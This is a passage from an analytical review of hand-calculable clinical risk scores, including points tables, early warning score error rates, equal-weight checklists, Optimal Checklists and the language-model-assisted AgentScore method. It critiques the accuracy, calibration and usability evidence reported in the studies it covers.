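For the same patient, this gives −5.07 + 2.227 + 1.785, which again rounds to −1.06. The conversion is possible only if the developers publish the averages and standard deviations. Someone who had only the original weights might multiply 0.41 by 76, which gives about 31 and a risk of almost 100%.

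The decimals and the exponential remain. A doctor can avoid the exponential if the decision depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose a hospital gives extra monitoring to patients with a risk of at least 20%, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.386. After dividing everything by 0.0293, the doctor only has to add the age to 36 times the creatinine and monitor the patient if the result is at least 126. The 76-year-old gets 76 + 61 = 137. But a hospital with a threshold of 10% would need to use 98 instead of 126, and each further input would add another multiplication.

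Many people find even guided arithmetic of this kind difficult. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people recruited online to work out yes-or-no predictions from three models with two to five numerical inputs. For the logistic regression, a worksheet set out each multiplication and addition, with instructions for typing the final formula into a search engine. Participants then had to work out the model's prediction if one input changed slightly. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly.

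| Model | Correct prediction | Correct after an input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so 64% is a poor result for a task with a worksheet. The participants were not clinicians, and the inputs were meaningless letters and numbers such as "a: −218", so a doctor might notice mistakes that the participants missed. The trees were easier because they required comparisons instead of multiplication, but accuracy fell as the paths grew longer.

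### Points tables and nomograms

A points table removes the need to multiply or compute an exponential. The table below applies the Framingham method to the invented model. One point represents the effect of ten years of age, and the points for each band come from its middle value.

| Age | Points | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 0 | 0.6 to under 1.0 | 0 |
| 50–59 | 1 | 1.0 to under 1.4 | 1 |
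| 60–69 | 2 | 1.4 to under 1.8 | 3 |
| 70–79 | 3 | 1.8 to under 2.2 | 4 |
| 80–89 | 4 | | |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 7% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 36% |

The table gives the 76-year-old 6 points and a risk of 24%, close to the 26% from the formula. The table is less accurate for patients near the edge of a band. It also gives 24% for a 70-year-old with a creatinine of 1.4, but the formula gives 17.5%. For the 76-year-old, a change in creatinine from 1.39 to 1.40 would raise the risk from 15% to 24% in the table, but only from 20.0% to 20.2% in the formula.

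Some of this jump comes from rounding. Each creatinine band is worth 1.43 points more than the one below it, so the exact values of 1.43, 2.87 and 4.30 round to 1, 3 and 4. If a point represented five years instead of ten, the creatinine bands would get 0, 3, 6 and 9 points. The steps would then be even, but the total could reach 17.

With only two inputs, the hospital could instead print a grid showing the risk for each of the 20 combinations of bands, and nobody would have to add anything. A grid soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, since six inputs with four bands each have 4,096 combinations.

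A nomogram, a printed diagram with one scale for each input, avoids the loss of precision from grouping values into bands. The user reads the points for each input from its scale, adds them up and finds the total on a last scale, which shows the risk. If each year of age above 40 were worth one point, each 0.1 mg/dL of creatinine above 0.6 would be worth about 3.6. The 76-year-old would then have about 75 points and the same 26% risk as before. Misreading a scale by two points would change that risk by about one percentage point. However, the user has to read fine markings and add two-digit numbers.

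### Reading a rule list in order

Stopping at the first matching line saves the most work for patients who match early. On the hospital readmission list, the user checks an average of 6.4 of the eight rules above the default, although several rules use the same facts. A list that puts the highest risks first is therefore quick to use for the patients who most need attention, but it saves little time across a whole ward.

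Skipping to a line that seems to fit can give the wrong risk, because each later line covers only patients whom no earlier line has captured. Suppose a doctor sees a patient after a mini-stroke and goes straight to line 3 of the stroke list, "transient ischaemic attack", which gives a risk of 23.8%. If the patient's record also contains a cerebrovascular disorder, line 2 applies and the risk is 47.8%. The items in CHADS2 can be checked in any order, because their points are simply added together.

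A missing fact in a rule list can also keep a doctor from using the lines below it. Suppose the doctor can't find out whether the record of the 78-year-old woman with hypertension and diabetes includes hemiplegia. The stroke list puts her risk at 58.9% if it does and at 8.7% if she has none of the listed diagnoses, and checking the later lines doesn't settle which figure applies. If the doctor were instead unsure about heart failure, her CHADS2 total would be 3 or 4, and the doctor could start from 3 and add a point later if heart failure were confirmed.

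Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues consider ordered evaluation poorly suited to the bedside. They argue that deeply nested logic makes people keep track of several branches and intermediate results, which is too much for a clinician who is short of time and often interrupted. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) similarly argues that going over all the higher-ranked rules for each prediction becomes impractical when a list is long.

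Experiments give these arguments only partial support. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a study in which Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people interpreted unordered rules faster and more accurately than a Bayesian rule list. That study tested whether people understood which patients the rules described, which is closer to auditing the rules than to working out one patient's result. For a single patient, the user can forget each line that doesn't apply and only has to remember their place in the list. The paper also cites a study in which ordered if-then-else text worked better than trees or tables for finding specific conditions, but warns that lists of more than about ten rules can be daunting.

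In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants made decisions faster with a decision list or a tree than with a small neural network, and found both easier to use. This is weak evidence for rule lists, because few people would expect a neural network to be easy to work through by hand. None of these experiments compared a short rule list with a short points score among clinicians.

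The objection to order is therefore strongest for long lists and for facts that arrive at different times, such as laboratory results. It is weaker for a list of four or five lines when the user already knows the answers. It doesn't apply to the CORELS recidivism list, because the order there makes no difference.

### How often staff get scores wrong

The best evidence on hand calculation comes from early warning scores, which nurses use to find hospital patients who are getting worse. Wong, Bonnici and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation*, describe one used in Oxford, which gives 0 to 3 points for each of six vital signs. Consider a patient with these measurements:

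| Vital sign | Measurement | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 38.0 °C | 37.4–38.3 | 1 |
| Heart rate | 115 a minute | 113–127 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 100 mm Hg | 97–101 | 1 |
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 22–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 93% | 91–93 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |

The total is 7. For a total of 3 or more, the hospital's rules require a review by a senior doctor and a new set of measurements within an hour.

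This is much easier than calculating a logistic regression, yet nurses often get such scores wrong. In *Calculating early warning scores*, Prytherch, Smith and colleagues (2006) compared pen and paper with a handheld computer in a classroom. *Improving accuracy and efficiency of early warning scores in acute care* (2009) tested 26 nurses on written cases, then again on their wards four weeks after the handhelds arrived there. In *Accuracy and Efficiency of Recording Pediatric Early Warning Scores*, Sefton, Lane and colleagues (2016) gave 23 nurses, medical students and other staff five cases to work through using a more complicated score for children.

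| Study | Wrong on paper | Wrong with handheld | Seconds on paper | Seconds with handheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prytherch and colleagues | 29% | 10% | 68 | 43 |
| *Improving accuracy and efficiency*, classroom | 42% | 4% | 38 | 35 |
| *Improving accuracy and efficiency*, ward | not tested | 12% | not tested | 24 |
| Sefton and colleagues | 44% | 5% | 98 | 68 |

Not every wrong score would change a patient's care. In the study by Prytherch and colleagues, about half of the wrong paper scores, or 14% of all paper scores, indicated the wrong clinical action. With the handheld, 5% of all scores did.

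Error rates on working wards vary just as widely. In *Modified Early Warning Scores*, Edwards, McKay and Van Leuvan (2010) checked 9,672 scores and found that 36% were wrong, and that 86% of the wrong scores were too low. In *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) found errors in 16.9% of 13,079 complete sets of observations from surgical patients in Oxford. The systematic review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* cites a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses reached the correct score.

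Most errors come from choosing the wrong points, not from adding them up. Edwards and colleagues found that in 70% of the wrong totals, the nurse had added correctly but given the wrong points to at least one vital sign. Only 20% were purely addition errors. Clifton and colleagues report that the two kinds of error were about equally common, but they counted a total as wrong whenever any of its points were wrong. Only 98 of their 2,212 faulty sets had the right points and a wrong total. Smaller point values would do little to prevent these mistakes, because the nurse would still have to find the right band for each measurement.

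The average error rate also obscures how often nurses made errors when accuracy mattered most. They got 55% of scores wrong immediately after a run of at least three 0s, compared with 3% within such a run. The difference is partly because a score of 0 is easy to get right; in stable runs above 0, the error rate was 28%. Over the whole study, including incomplete sets, nurses failed to record an alerting score for a third of the observations that called for one.

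Clifton and colleagues suggest that some of these errors were good judgement. When a nurse wrongly recorded an alert, the patient's next observations justified one 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a correct score with no alert. When a nurse missed an alert, the patient was also more likely to be below the threshold next time than after a correct alert. The nurses may have seen something that the score leaves out. But there may be a simpler explanation, because the comparison did not match patients by their correct score. If a patient is one point below the threshold, a small scoring error is enough to trigger a false alert and a small deterioration is enough to trigger a real one.

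The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If borderline patients account for the pattern, correct arithmetic is enough. If nurses do notice things the score leaves out, replacing their totals with a computer's would lose information unless they could record their concern separately. The Oxford score allows this, since a worried nurse can call a doctor whatever the total.

### Leaving the calculation to software

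These results strongly favor software, and they may make it seem unimportant that a model can be calculated by hand. A phone can calculate an exponential as easily as it adds three numbers. If staff always have a working device, a hospital could use the logistic regression instead of the points table and keep the precision the table loses. The American transplant system already does this with MELD 3.0.

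Software can also make a score available sooner. At a children's hospital in Washington, nurses used to work out a warning score in their heads and type it into the record later. *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores* (Dean, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when the record system began to calculate the score. Accuracy rose from 71% to 100%, although the study could detect only scores that were too low. The typical delay before the score appeared in the record fell from 54 minutes to 20.

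The size of the benefit to patients is less clear. The University of Bradford's *Study shows fall in hospital death rates* reports that deaths fell by more than 15% at two large British hospitals after nurses replaced paper charts with handheld computers. A before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effect of the computers from the effects of other improvements or a different mix of patients.

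Wong and colleagues had a better comparison, because four Oxford hospitals changed from paper to tablets a few wards at a time while keeping the same score. They studied 12,802 admissions in which a patient reached the threshold of 3 points. The median time to the next set of observations was 128 minutes with paper and 131 minutes with tablets, and the patient outcomes they measured did not differ. The hospitals did not randomize the order of the wards, and only 1,084 of the admissions were in the paper group. The rules required new observations within an hour, but the typical patient in either group waited more than two, and better arithmetic could not fix this delay because it occurred after the nurse had the score.

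Calculation is also a small part of the work before that point. *A smart all-in-one device to measure vital signs in admitted patients* reports that a complete early warning score takes about six minutes, including the measurements. The handheld computer in the study by Prytherch and colleagues saved 25 seconds.

### When the software is missing or wrong

The argument for software assumes it is available when someone needs the score. Dean and colleagues warn that nurses may struggle to calculate the score when the record system is down, and may gradually lose their understanding of it. Their hospital put a reference table in the electronic form to keep nurses familiar with the score, but nurses would need a printed copy during an outage. A printed table would also work in a clinic without reliable electricity or phones, but not in one without a laboratory, because the invented model's points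 table requires a creatinine result, just as the formula does.

In an emergency, the software may be running but lack an input. *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)* (Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in a Sheffield emergency department that calculates a score only after staff have entered every vital sign. A nurse working by hand can use an incomplete set. If the temperature is missing, the other five signs still give the patient in the example above 6 points, twice the Oxford threshold, so the nurse can call a doctor at once.

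Incomplete sets of observations are common. In the Oxford ward study, Clifton and colleagues found that 11.4% of all sets lacked a temperature. Incomplete sets were about twice as likely as complete ones to contain observations that warranted an alert (15.1% against 7.6%). A program that waits for the last measurement would therefore show no score for some of the patients at highest risk. Developers could avoid this by displaying the points so far, which is easy when no points are negative.

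Software can also produce a wrong score from a wrong entry. In the study by Sefton and colleagues, all six wrong scores on the handheld came from incorrect entries. The device prevented some other input errors. It chose the right chart for each child's age, whereas staff using paper chose the wrong one in 7% of cases, and it rejected impossible values such as an oxygen saturation above 100%.

Such checks are harder to write when a strange value may be real. The Sheffield system gave 3 points to any vital sign recorded as zero, and 3 points for a single sign were enough to flag a patient as urgent. The score is correct if the patient is in such severe shock that nobody can measure a blood pressure, but not if the equipment has failed. Goodacre and colleagues had to check the zeros against hospital records and, where a device seemed to have failed, replace the zero with the next measurement.

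A nurse who sees "temperature 0 °C: 3 points" on the screen can recognize a failed thermometer and subtract the points, but would have no reason to suspect the thermometer if the screen showed only the total.

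## Checklists designed for use by hand

A points table usually starts as a regression that someone later simplifies, whereas the developers of a unit-weighted checklist fix its form before they learn anything from data. Every item is a yes-or-no question worth one point, and the prediction is positive when at least N of the M answers are yes. CURB-65, a checklist for pneumonia, has five items: confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or older. A total of 3 or more suggests treatment in hospital. The user doesn't have to look up how many points a measurement earns, which is the step that caused most of the errors in early warning scores. But the developers can't let one item count more than another.

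### Why equal weights can work

Giving every item the same weight often reduces accuracy only slightly. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared ordinary regression with "improper" linear models, whose weights are not fitted to the outcome. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the actual outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The random weights had the right sign but an arbitrary size, and their column shows the average over 10,000 models.

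| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 psychology students | 0.33–0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression predicted better than equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 patients for each of the 11 test scores. The data on grades covered 90 students and ten measures, or nine students per measure. With so few cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per input before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights.

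Equal weights also do well because moderate changes in the weights hardly change the predictions. Suppose the best prediction from two uncorrelated inputs on the same scale is X + 2Y. The correlation between X + Y and X + 2Y is 3/√10, or 0.95. If the best weights gave a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, equal weights would still give 0.57. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because performance changes very little near the best weights.

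For this result to hold, the developer must know whether each input makes the outcome more or less likely, because an input with the wrong sign pushes the prediction the wrong way. The inputs also should not be negatively correlated with one another. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.98, but if they have a correlation of −0.8, it falls to 0.71. Useless inputs also make the prediction worse, because equal weighting counts them as much as useful ones. If three useless inputs are added to one good one, and all four are uncorrelated, the sum's correlation with the outcome is half that of the good input alone. Dawes quotes an earlier paper of his own, which says that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then to know how to add.

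Unlike the sums Dawes studied, a checklist gives each item one point without standardizing it. Dawes divided each input by its standard deviation before adding the inputs together. A yes-or-no item that applies to half of all patients has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one that applies to 2% has a standard deviation of 0.14, so standardizing would give the rarer item about 3.6 times as many points.

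Critics objected that correlations don't reflect that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparisons, such as filling a fixed number of university places with the best applicants, and that correlation suits these well. That reply is weaker in medicine, where a doctor often has to decide whether one patient's risk is high enough to justify treatment, because a sum with equal weights ranks patients without estimating their risk.

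Dawes thought that people choose and interpret evidence well but combine it badly. In one study he cites, specialists rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The specialists' overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on their feature ratings did. A checklist combines the evidence by counting items, but somebody still has to choose the items and their cut-offs.

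### Optimal Checklists

Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, developed a program that makes this choice. They note that most medical checklists come from expert panels or from simplified regressions, and neither method shows whether a better checklist exists. Their program minimizes

missed cases + W × false alarms + ε₁ × M + ε₂ × N

W sets how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed case. The last two terms are so small that they only break ties, first in favour of fewer items and then in favour of a lower threshold, because the user can stop counting once they reach it.

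An integer program expresses these errors as inequalities. For each person, a variable z is 1 if the checklist is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a person with the outcome meets k items, the constraint is B × z ≥ N − k, where N is the threshold and B is a sufficiently large constant. If N is 3 and k is 2, the right side is 1, so z must be 1 and the program counts a missed case. If k is 3, the right side is 0 and z can be 0. For someone without the outcome, the constraint is B × z ≥ k − N + 1, so z must be 1 when k is 3 or more.

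The program can also choose cut-offs. Developers offer several for each measurement, and the checklist may use at most one of them. Developers can add other requirements, such as a limit on missed cases or a rule that a checklist with an item about coughing must also have one about fever.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven medical problems, allowing each checklist at most eight items and an hour of computing. They repeated records of the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, so predicting "no" for everyone would give an error of 50%. The table gives the average error in five-fold cross-validation. The "rounded regression" checklists were made by fitting a lasso model and giving one point to each item left in it. XGBoost is a boosted-tree method.

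| Prediction | Optimal checklist | Rounded regression | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention deficit disorder | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 8.7% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Heart disease | 16.7% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 54.5% |
| Death after cardiogenic shock | 22.6% | 23.0% | 21.6% | 26.3% | 83.2% |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | 29.2% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 28.0% | 80.4% |
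| Death after kidney failure | 33.8% | 37.9% | 30.9% | 25.3% | 82.4% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 33.9% | 34.2% | 33.0% | 36.6% | 73.4% |

On five of the problems, the checklist was better than logistic regression or at most one percentage point worse. On the other two it was 3 to 4 points worse, and for kidney failure it was 8.5 points worse than XGBoost. Although the checklists are called "optimal", only the one for attention deficit disorder was proven to be so. The heart disease checklist had a training error of 13.6% and an optimality gap of 54.5%, so another checklist might have an error as low as 6.2%. A developer who finds 13.6% too high can't tell from these results whether checklists are unsuitable for the problem or the solver needs more time.

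The resulting checklists can be simple. The one for readmission predicts a return to hospital if at least three of six items apply: an admission in the past year, at least 14 bed days, a stay of at least eight days, chronic or uncontrolled pain, mood problems in the past five years, and substance abuse in the past month.

Zhang and colleagues also shortened a 20-question questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder that can take over ten minutes. They required a checklist of at most eight questions that missed at most 5% of the people in the training data whom the full version flags. The resulting checklist has eight items and flags anyone who meets at least four. Six items require an answer of at least "moderately", while "a little bit" is enough for the question about blame and "quite a bit" is necessary for feeling distant from others. In the test group, the checklist agreed with the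 full questionnaire for 90.9% of people and missed 6.3% of those it should have flagged, slightly over the limit set for the training data. These figures measure agreement with the full questionnaire, so they don't show how well either version detects the disorder.

Requirements that hold in training can fail more seriously for small groups. In the kidney data, the first checklist's false-alarm rates for Black women and white men differed by 54.5 percentage points in the test data. Zhang and colleagues then limited such differences to 15 points in training, across six groups defined by sex and race, but the difference between these two groups in the test data fell only to 30.6 points. The test data included only a fifth of the 1,722 patients, so some of the groups must have been very small.

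### The conditions behind AgentScore

Zhang and colleagues' program chooses from items that somebody has already written. A doctor might want an item that the record doesn't contain as such, for example a fall in lung function since last year. AgentScore, the system of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, uses a language model to propose such items and ordinary statistics to test them. It aims for scores that meet five conditions:

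1. Parsimony: there are only a few rules, at most six in the experiments.
2. Interpretability: each rule is a clinically meaningful statement about routinely collected facts.
3. Memorability: each rule is a yes-or-no condition worth one point, with little nested logic.
4. Operational deployability: a person can work out the score beside the patient, without software to run the model.
5. Predictive adequacy: the score ranks patients acceptably well and is acceptably calibrated for the population in question.

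To support these conditions, the researchers surveyed 18 established medical scores and argued that successful ones are short and simple. Half of the 18 have five items or fewer. The case for one point per item is weaker, because only six of the scores have a maximum total equal to their number of items, as any score with one point per item must. CHA2DS2-VASc and several other widely used scores give some items more than one point.

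The rules must follow a fixed grammar. The table shows the kinds of rules it allows, mostly with examples from the finished checklists, and what each kind requires of the user.

| Kind of rule | Example | Work for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | blood urea nitrogen of 30 or more | compare two numbers |
| Range | creatinine from 1.5 to 5.0 | compare with both ends |
| Fact or category | emergency or urgent admission | look it up |
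| Count | at least two of several abnormal findings | check each finding |
| And/or combination | white cell count of 10 or more and bicarbonate of 25 or less | check both |
| Ratio or difference | heart rate divided by mean blood pressure is 1.5 or more | divide or subtract |
| Change over time | lung function at least 15% below its five-year best | find old results and calculate |
| Position in a population | creatinine in the highest quarter | know the cut-off for that population |

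The researchers estimate that this grammar allows roughly 7.6 trillion rules with 50 measurements. Testing each for a tenth of a second would take about 24,000 years, so they use a language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, to suggest rules that are likely to make medical sense.

### How AgentScore builds a checklist

The language model receives a description of the task, the names of the variables and summary statistics, but no individual records. It proposes one to three rules in each of up to 100 rounds. A program then calculates each rule's AUC and rejects any rule below 0.60. For a single yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of its sensitivity (the share of people with the outcome who meet the rule) and its specificity (the share of people without the outcome who don't). If 40% of the patients who died and 20% of the survivors meet a rule, its AUC is (0.40 + 0.80)/2, or 0.60, and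 it just passes.

This filter excludes rare but strongly predictive signs. If 5% of the patients who died had a certain finding and no survivor did, its AUC would be only 0.525, even though everyone with the finding died. The minimum support requirement in Bayesian Rule Lists has a similar effect.

The program also rejects any rule that nearly duplicates one already in the pool. To measure the overlap, it takes the patients with the outcome who meet at least one of the two rules and calculates the share who meet both. The usual limit is 0.95 in the table of settings but 0.90 in the text beside it. The program then asks the language model, in a separate request, whether the rule is medically plausible, and rejects it if the answer is no.

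In the last stage, the language model assembles a checklist of up to six rules from the pool. It receives the checklist's results on validation data and may swap rules over ten rounds. The program keeps the version with the best result and sets the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Each training run takes 23 to 68 minutes and costs about $1.12 in language model fees, but the finished checklist can be used without the model.

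When the language model wrote checklists without the statistical checks, the mean AUC over eight tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.59. It was 0.69 without the rounds of refinement, 0.69 without the check for duplicates and 0.70 without the requirement to mix different kinds of rules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2 did only slightly worse than GPT-5. Most of the accuracy therefore depends on testing the model's suggestions against data.

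### Accuracy on eight hospital tasks

Two of the tasks used the eICU records of intensive-care patients at 208 American hospitals, and the other six used records from a Boston hospital. The table gives the AUC for each task.

| Task | Share with the outcome | AgentScore | Optimal Checklists | FasterRisk | RiskSLIM | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, atrial fibrillation | 5.4% | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
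| Death, heart failure | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Acute kidney injury | 13.4% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Long stay, chronic lung disease | 42.0% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Long stay, lung cancer | 44.6% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Long stay, pneumonia | 46.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Over three days in intensive care | 25.3% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
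| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Mean | | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A checklist of six one-point items came within 0.01 of logistic regression on average, which agrees well with Dawes's result. AgentScore also had a higher mean than the three other score learners, but it beat all of them on only three of the eight tasks. AutoScore, whose points can add up to 100, had a mean of 0.72.

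Optimal Checklists was the best of the four score learners on the three tasks where nearly half the records had the outcome, and did worse than AgentScore on the other five. This may be because it minimises the number of errors, which favours predicting "no" for everyone when the outcome is rare, as with the weapon searches. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by repeating records of the rarer outcome, but the account of the AgentScore experiments doesn't mention this step. AgentScore selected its own checklists by AUC, which was also the measure used in the comparison.

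FasterRisk and RiskSLIM were also at a disadvantage, because they could use only −1, 0 and 1 as points instead of their usual range of −5 to 5. The restriction was a reasonable way to compare models of similar simplicity, but the 0.68 doesn't measure how well FasterRisk performs with its usual settings. The restriction also makes FasterRisk's lead over AgentScore on intensive-care stays more impressive.

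The methods also received different inputs. AgentScore could use changes over time, while methods that don't handle repeated measurements received only the last value of each. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, giving every method the same pool of rules. FasterRisk's mean rose from 0.68 to 0.69, and the solver behind Optimal Checklists reached 0.65. The new rules therefore account for only part of AgentScore's advantage, and the way it combines them also seems to matter.

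Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues exclude CORELS and Bayesian Rule Lists because people have to read their rules in order, so the experiments don't show whether such lists would be less accurate or harder to use. It is also unclear whether the decision tree in the comparison would be harder to use. It had the highest mean, and because it was at most four levels deep, each patient needed at most four comparisons and no addition. A full tree of that depth can contain 15 different questions, which makes it hard to remember, but a printed copy might be quicker to use than a six-item checklist.

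All the AUCs may be higher than a doctor could achieve at admission, because when a patient had no earlier value for a measurement, the researchers used a later one if it existed. According to their appendix, the models for deaths and kidney injury could use results from up to 245 hours after admission, though the table of tasks lists these predictions as made at admission. Unless 245 is a misprint, a high creatinine on the sixth day could be a sign of the kidney injury that the model was supposed to predict.

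The experiments also leave out half of the fifth condition, calibration. To calculate AUCs, the researchers turned each total into a probability by dividing it by the number of rules. Three out of six would mean a 50% risk of death, in a group where about 5% of patients die. The division doesn't affect the ranking, and observed death rates did rise with the total in nearly every case. A usable checklist would have to print the observed rate for each total.

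### Tests in other hospitals and countries

Two further experiments tested checklists on patients from places other than where the checklists were developed. In the first, AgentScore was trained to predict deaths in intensive care at one hospital and reached an AUC of 0.74 at another, higher than two established scores, SOFA and SAPS-I. Optimal Checklists did slightly better, at 0.76, but this result appears only in an appendix on missing data.

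The second experiment concerned cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. The researchers trained on a British registry and tested on a Canadian one. AgentScore scored 0.60, which is poor but better than the guidelines for referring patients for a lung transplant. Optimal Checklists scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Deaths were far more common in the Canadian data (32.0%) than in the British data (4.9%), perhaps because the follow-up periods differed. A risk estimated from the British data would therefore be much too low for the Canadian patients as the study defined them.

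The appendix also reports that removing a random 25% of measurements lowered the AUC for intensive care from 0.74 to 0.69. By default, a rule with a missing input counts as not met. The researchers call this conservative, but it is the less cautious choice for a patient who is getting worse, because each missing result can only lower the total.

### What the finished checklists contain

This is the checklist for deaths from cystic fibrosis. FEV1 is the amount of air a person can breathe out in one second, expressed here as a percentage of the value expected in a healthy person.

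| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV1 at least 15% below its best value in five years | 1 |
| FEV1 of 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV1 of 30% or less | 1 |
| Intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home | 1 |

Two points mean high risk. Anyone with an FEV1 of 30% or less meets both the second and third items, and so reaches the threshold on FEV1 alone. In effect, an FEV1 above 50% scores no points, one above 30% and up to 50% scores one, and one of 30% or less scores two, so the checklist is a points table with unequal weights. This may be medically sound, because very poor lung function is more dangerous than moderately poor lung function. But it weakens the claim that equal weights are enough, and a reader who assumes that the four items represent separate problems will misunderstand the score.

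The check for duplicates doesn't prevent this. If 200 of the people who died had an FEV1 of 50% or less, and 90 of them had 30% or less, the overlap would be 90/200, or 0.45, far below the limit. Zhang and colleagues' rule of one item per measurement would have excluded the combination.

The checklist for deaths from heart failure has a more serious problem, which is that a rising white cell count can lower a patient's score. Three of its six items are a ratio of bicarbonate to chloride below 0.2, a white cell count of at least 10 with bicarbonate of at most 25, and a white cell count from 10 to 20. Suppose a patient has a bicarbonate of 18, a chloride of 100 and a white cell count of 12, and scores no points on the other three items. The total is 3, which meets the high-risk threshold. If the white cell count rises to 25, usually a worse sign, the last item no longer applies, so the total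 falls to 2 and the patient is no longer classed as high risk. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues print this checklist as an example of a compact, auditable score. Anyone who checks it line by line can find the fault, but neither the statistical tests nor the language model's plausibility check prevented it.

Some of the items are also hard to work out by hand. The checklist for patients who may need drugs to raise their blood pressure includes a heart rate of at least 1.5 times the mean blood pressure. The mean counts the lower reading twice, so for a blood pressure of 110/70 it is (110 + 70 + 70)/3, or 83, and the item applies from a heart rate of 125. Most monitors display the mean, but a nurse with a manual cuff would have to calculate it. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues suggest that computers could calculate such quantities when laboratory results arrive, which is sensible in a modern hospital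 but makes the score depend on software again.

To score an item about change over time, the user needs old records as well as arithmetic, and the item can be ambiguous. If a patient's best FEV1 in five years was 60% and is now 50%, it has fallen by 10 percentage points, or by 17% of its earlier value. The first item in the cystic fibrosis checklist applies under one of these readings but not the other.

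Rules that compare a patient with a population are easier to fix. The developers can replace "creatinine in the highest quarter", or a rule about standard deviations from the average, with a numeric cut-off. As with AutoScore's percentile cut-offs, the number depends on whose records they use.

### What 18 clinicians preferred

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four AgentScore checklists with FasterRisk scores for the same tasks, which produced 72 judgements per question. Sixteen of the clinicians had at least six years' experience. They did not know which system had produced which score, and the researchers told them to assume that both were equally accurate.

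| Question | Preferred AgentScore | Preferred FasterRisk |
|---|---|---|
| Which better matches the reasoning in guidelines? | 85% | 15% |
| Which is easier to apply at the bedside under time pressure? | 71% | 29% |
| Which would you rather use, if both were externally validated? | 81% | 19% |

Asked for an overall preference, 12 chose AgentScore, one chose FasterRisk and five had no preference.

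These answers show what the clinicians liked, but nobody measured how quickly or correctly they could use either score. The 72 judgements came from only 18 people, so they are not independent, but the significance tests treat them as independent. Only a third of the clinicians gave the same answer about ease of use for all four tasks.

The study also used different versions of FasterRisk to test accuracy and ease of use. In the accuracy tests, FasterRisk could assign only −1, 0 or 1 point to each item, but according to the clinicians' comments, the scores they saw had points such as 3 and 5, which would require mental arithmetic. Allowing larger points in the accuracy tests might have narrowed the gap, and the clinicians might have preferred a version with single points to the one they saw. Differences in the items could also explain part of the preference for AgentScore, since the clinicians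 particularly liked its ratios.

The clinicians' general opinions offer less support for the five conditions. On a scale from 1 to 5, their willingness to use one-point checklists averaged 4.33, but their willingness to use scores that require mental arithmetic was also high, at 3.89. They rated the importance of memorability at 3.22 on average, close to neutral. Their trust in a score generated by AI averaged 2.72, but rose to 4.39 for one validated on 50,000 patients. Judging by these answers, evidence that a score works would persuade them more than how easy it is to remember.

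### Clinical rules as computer programs

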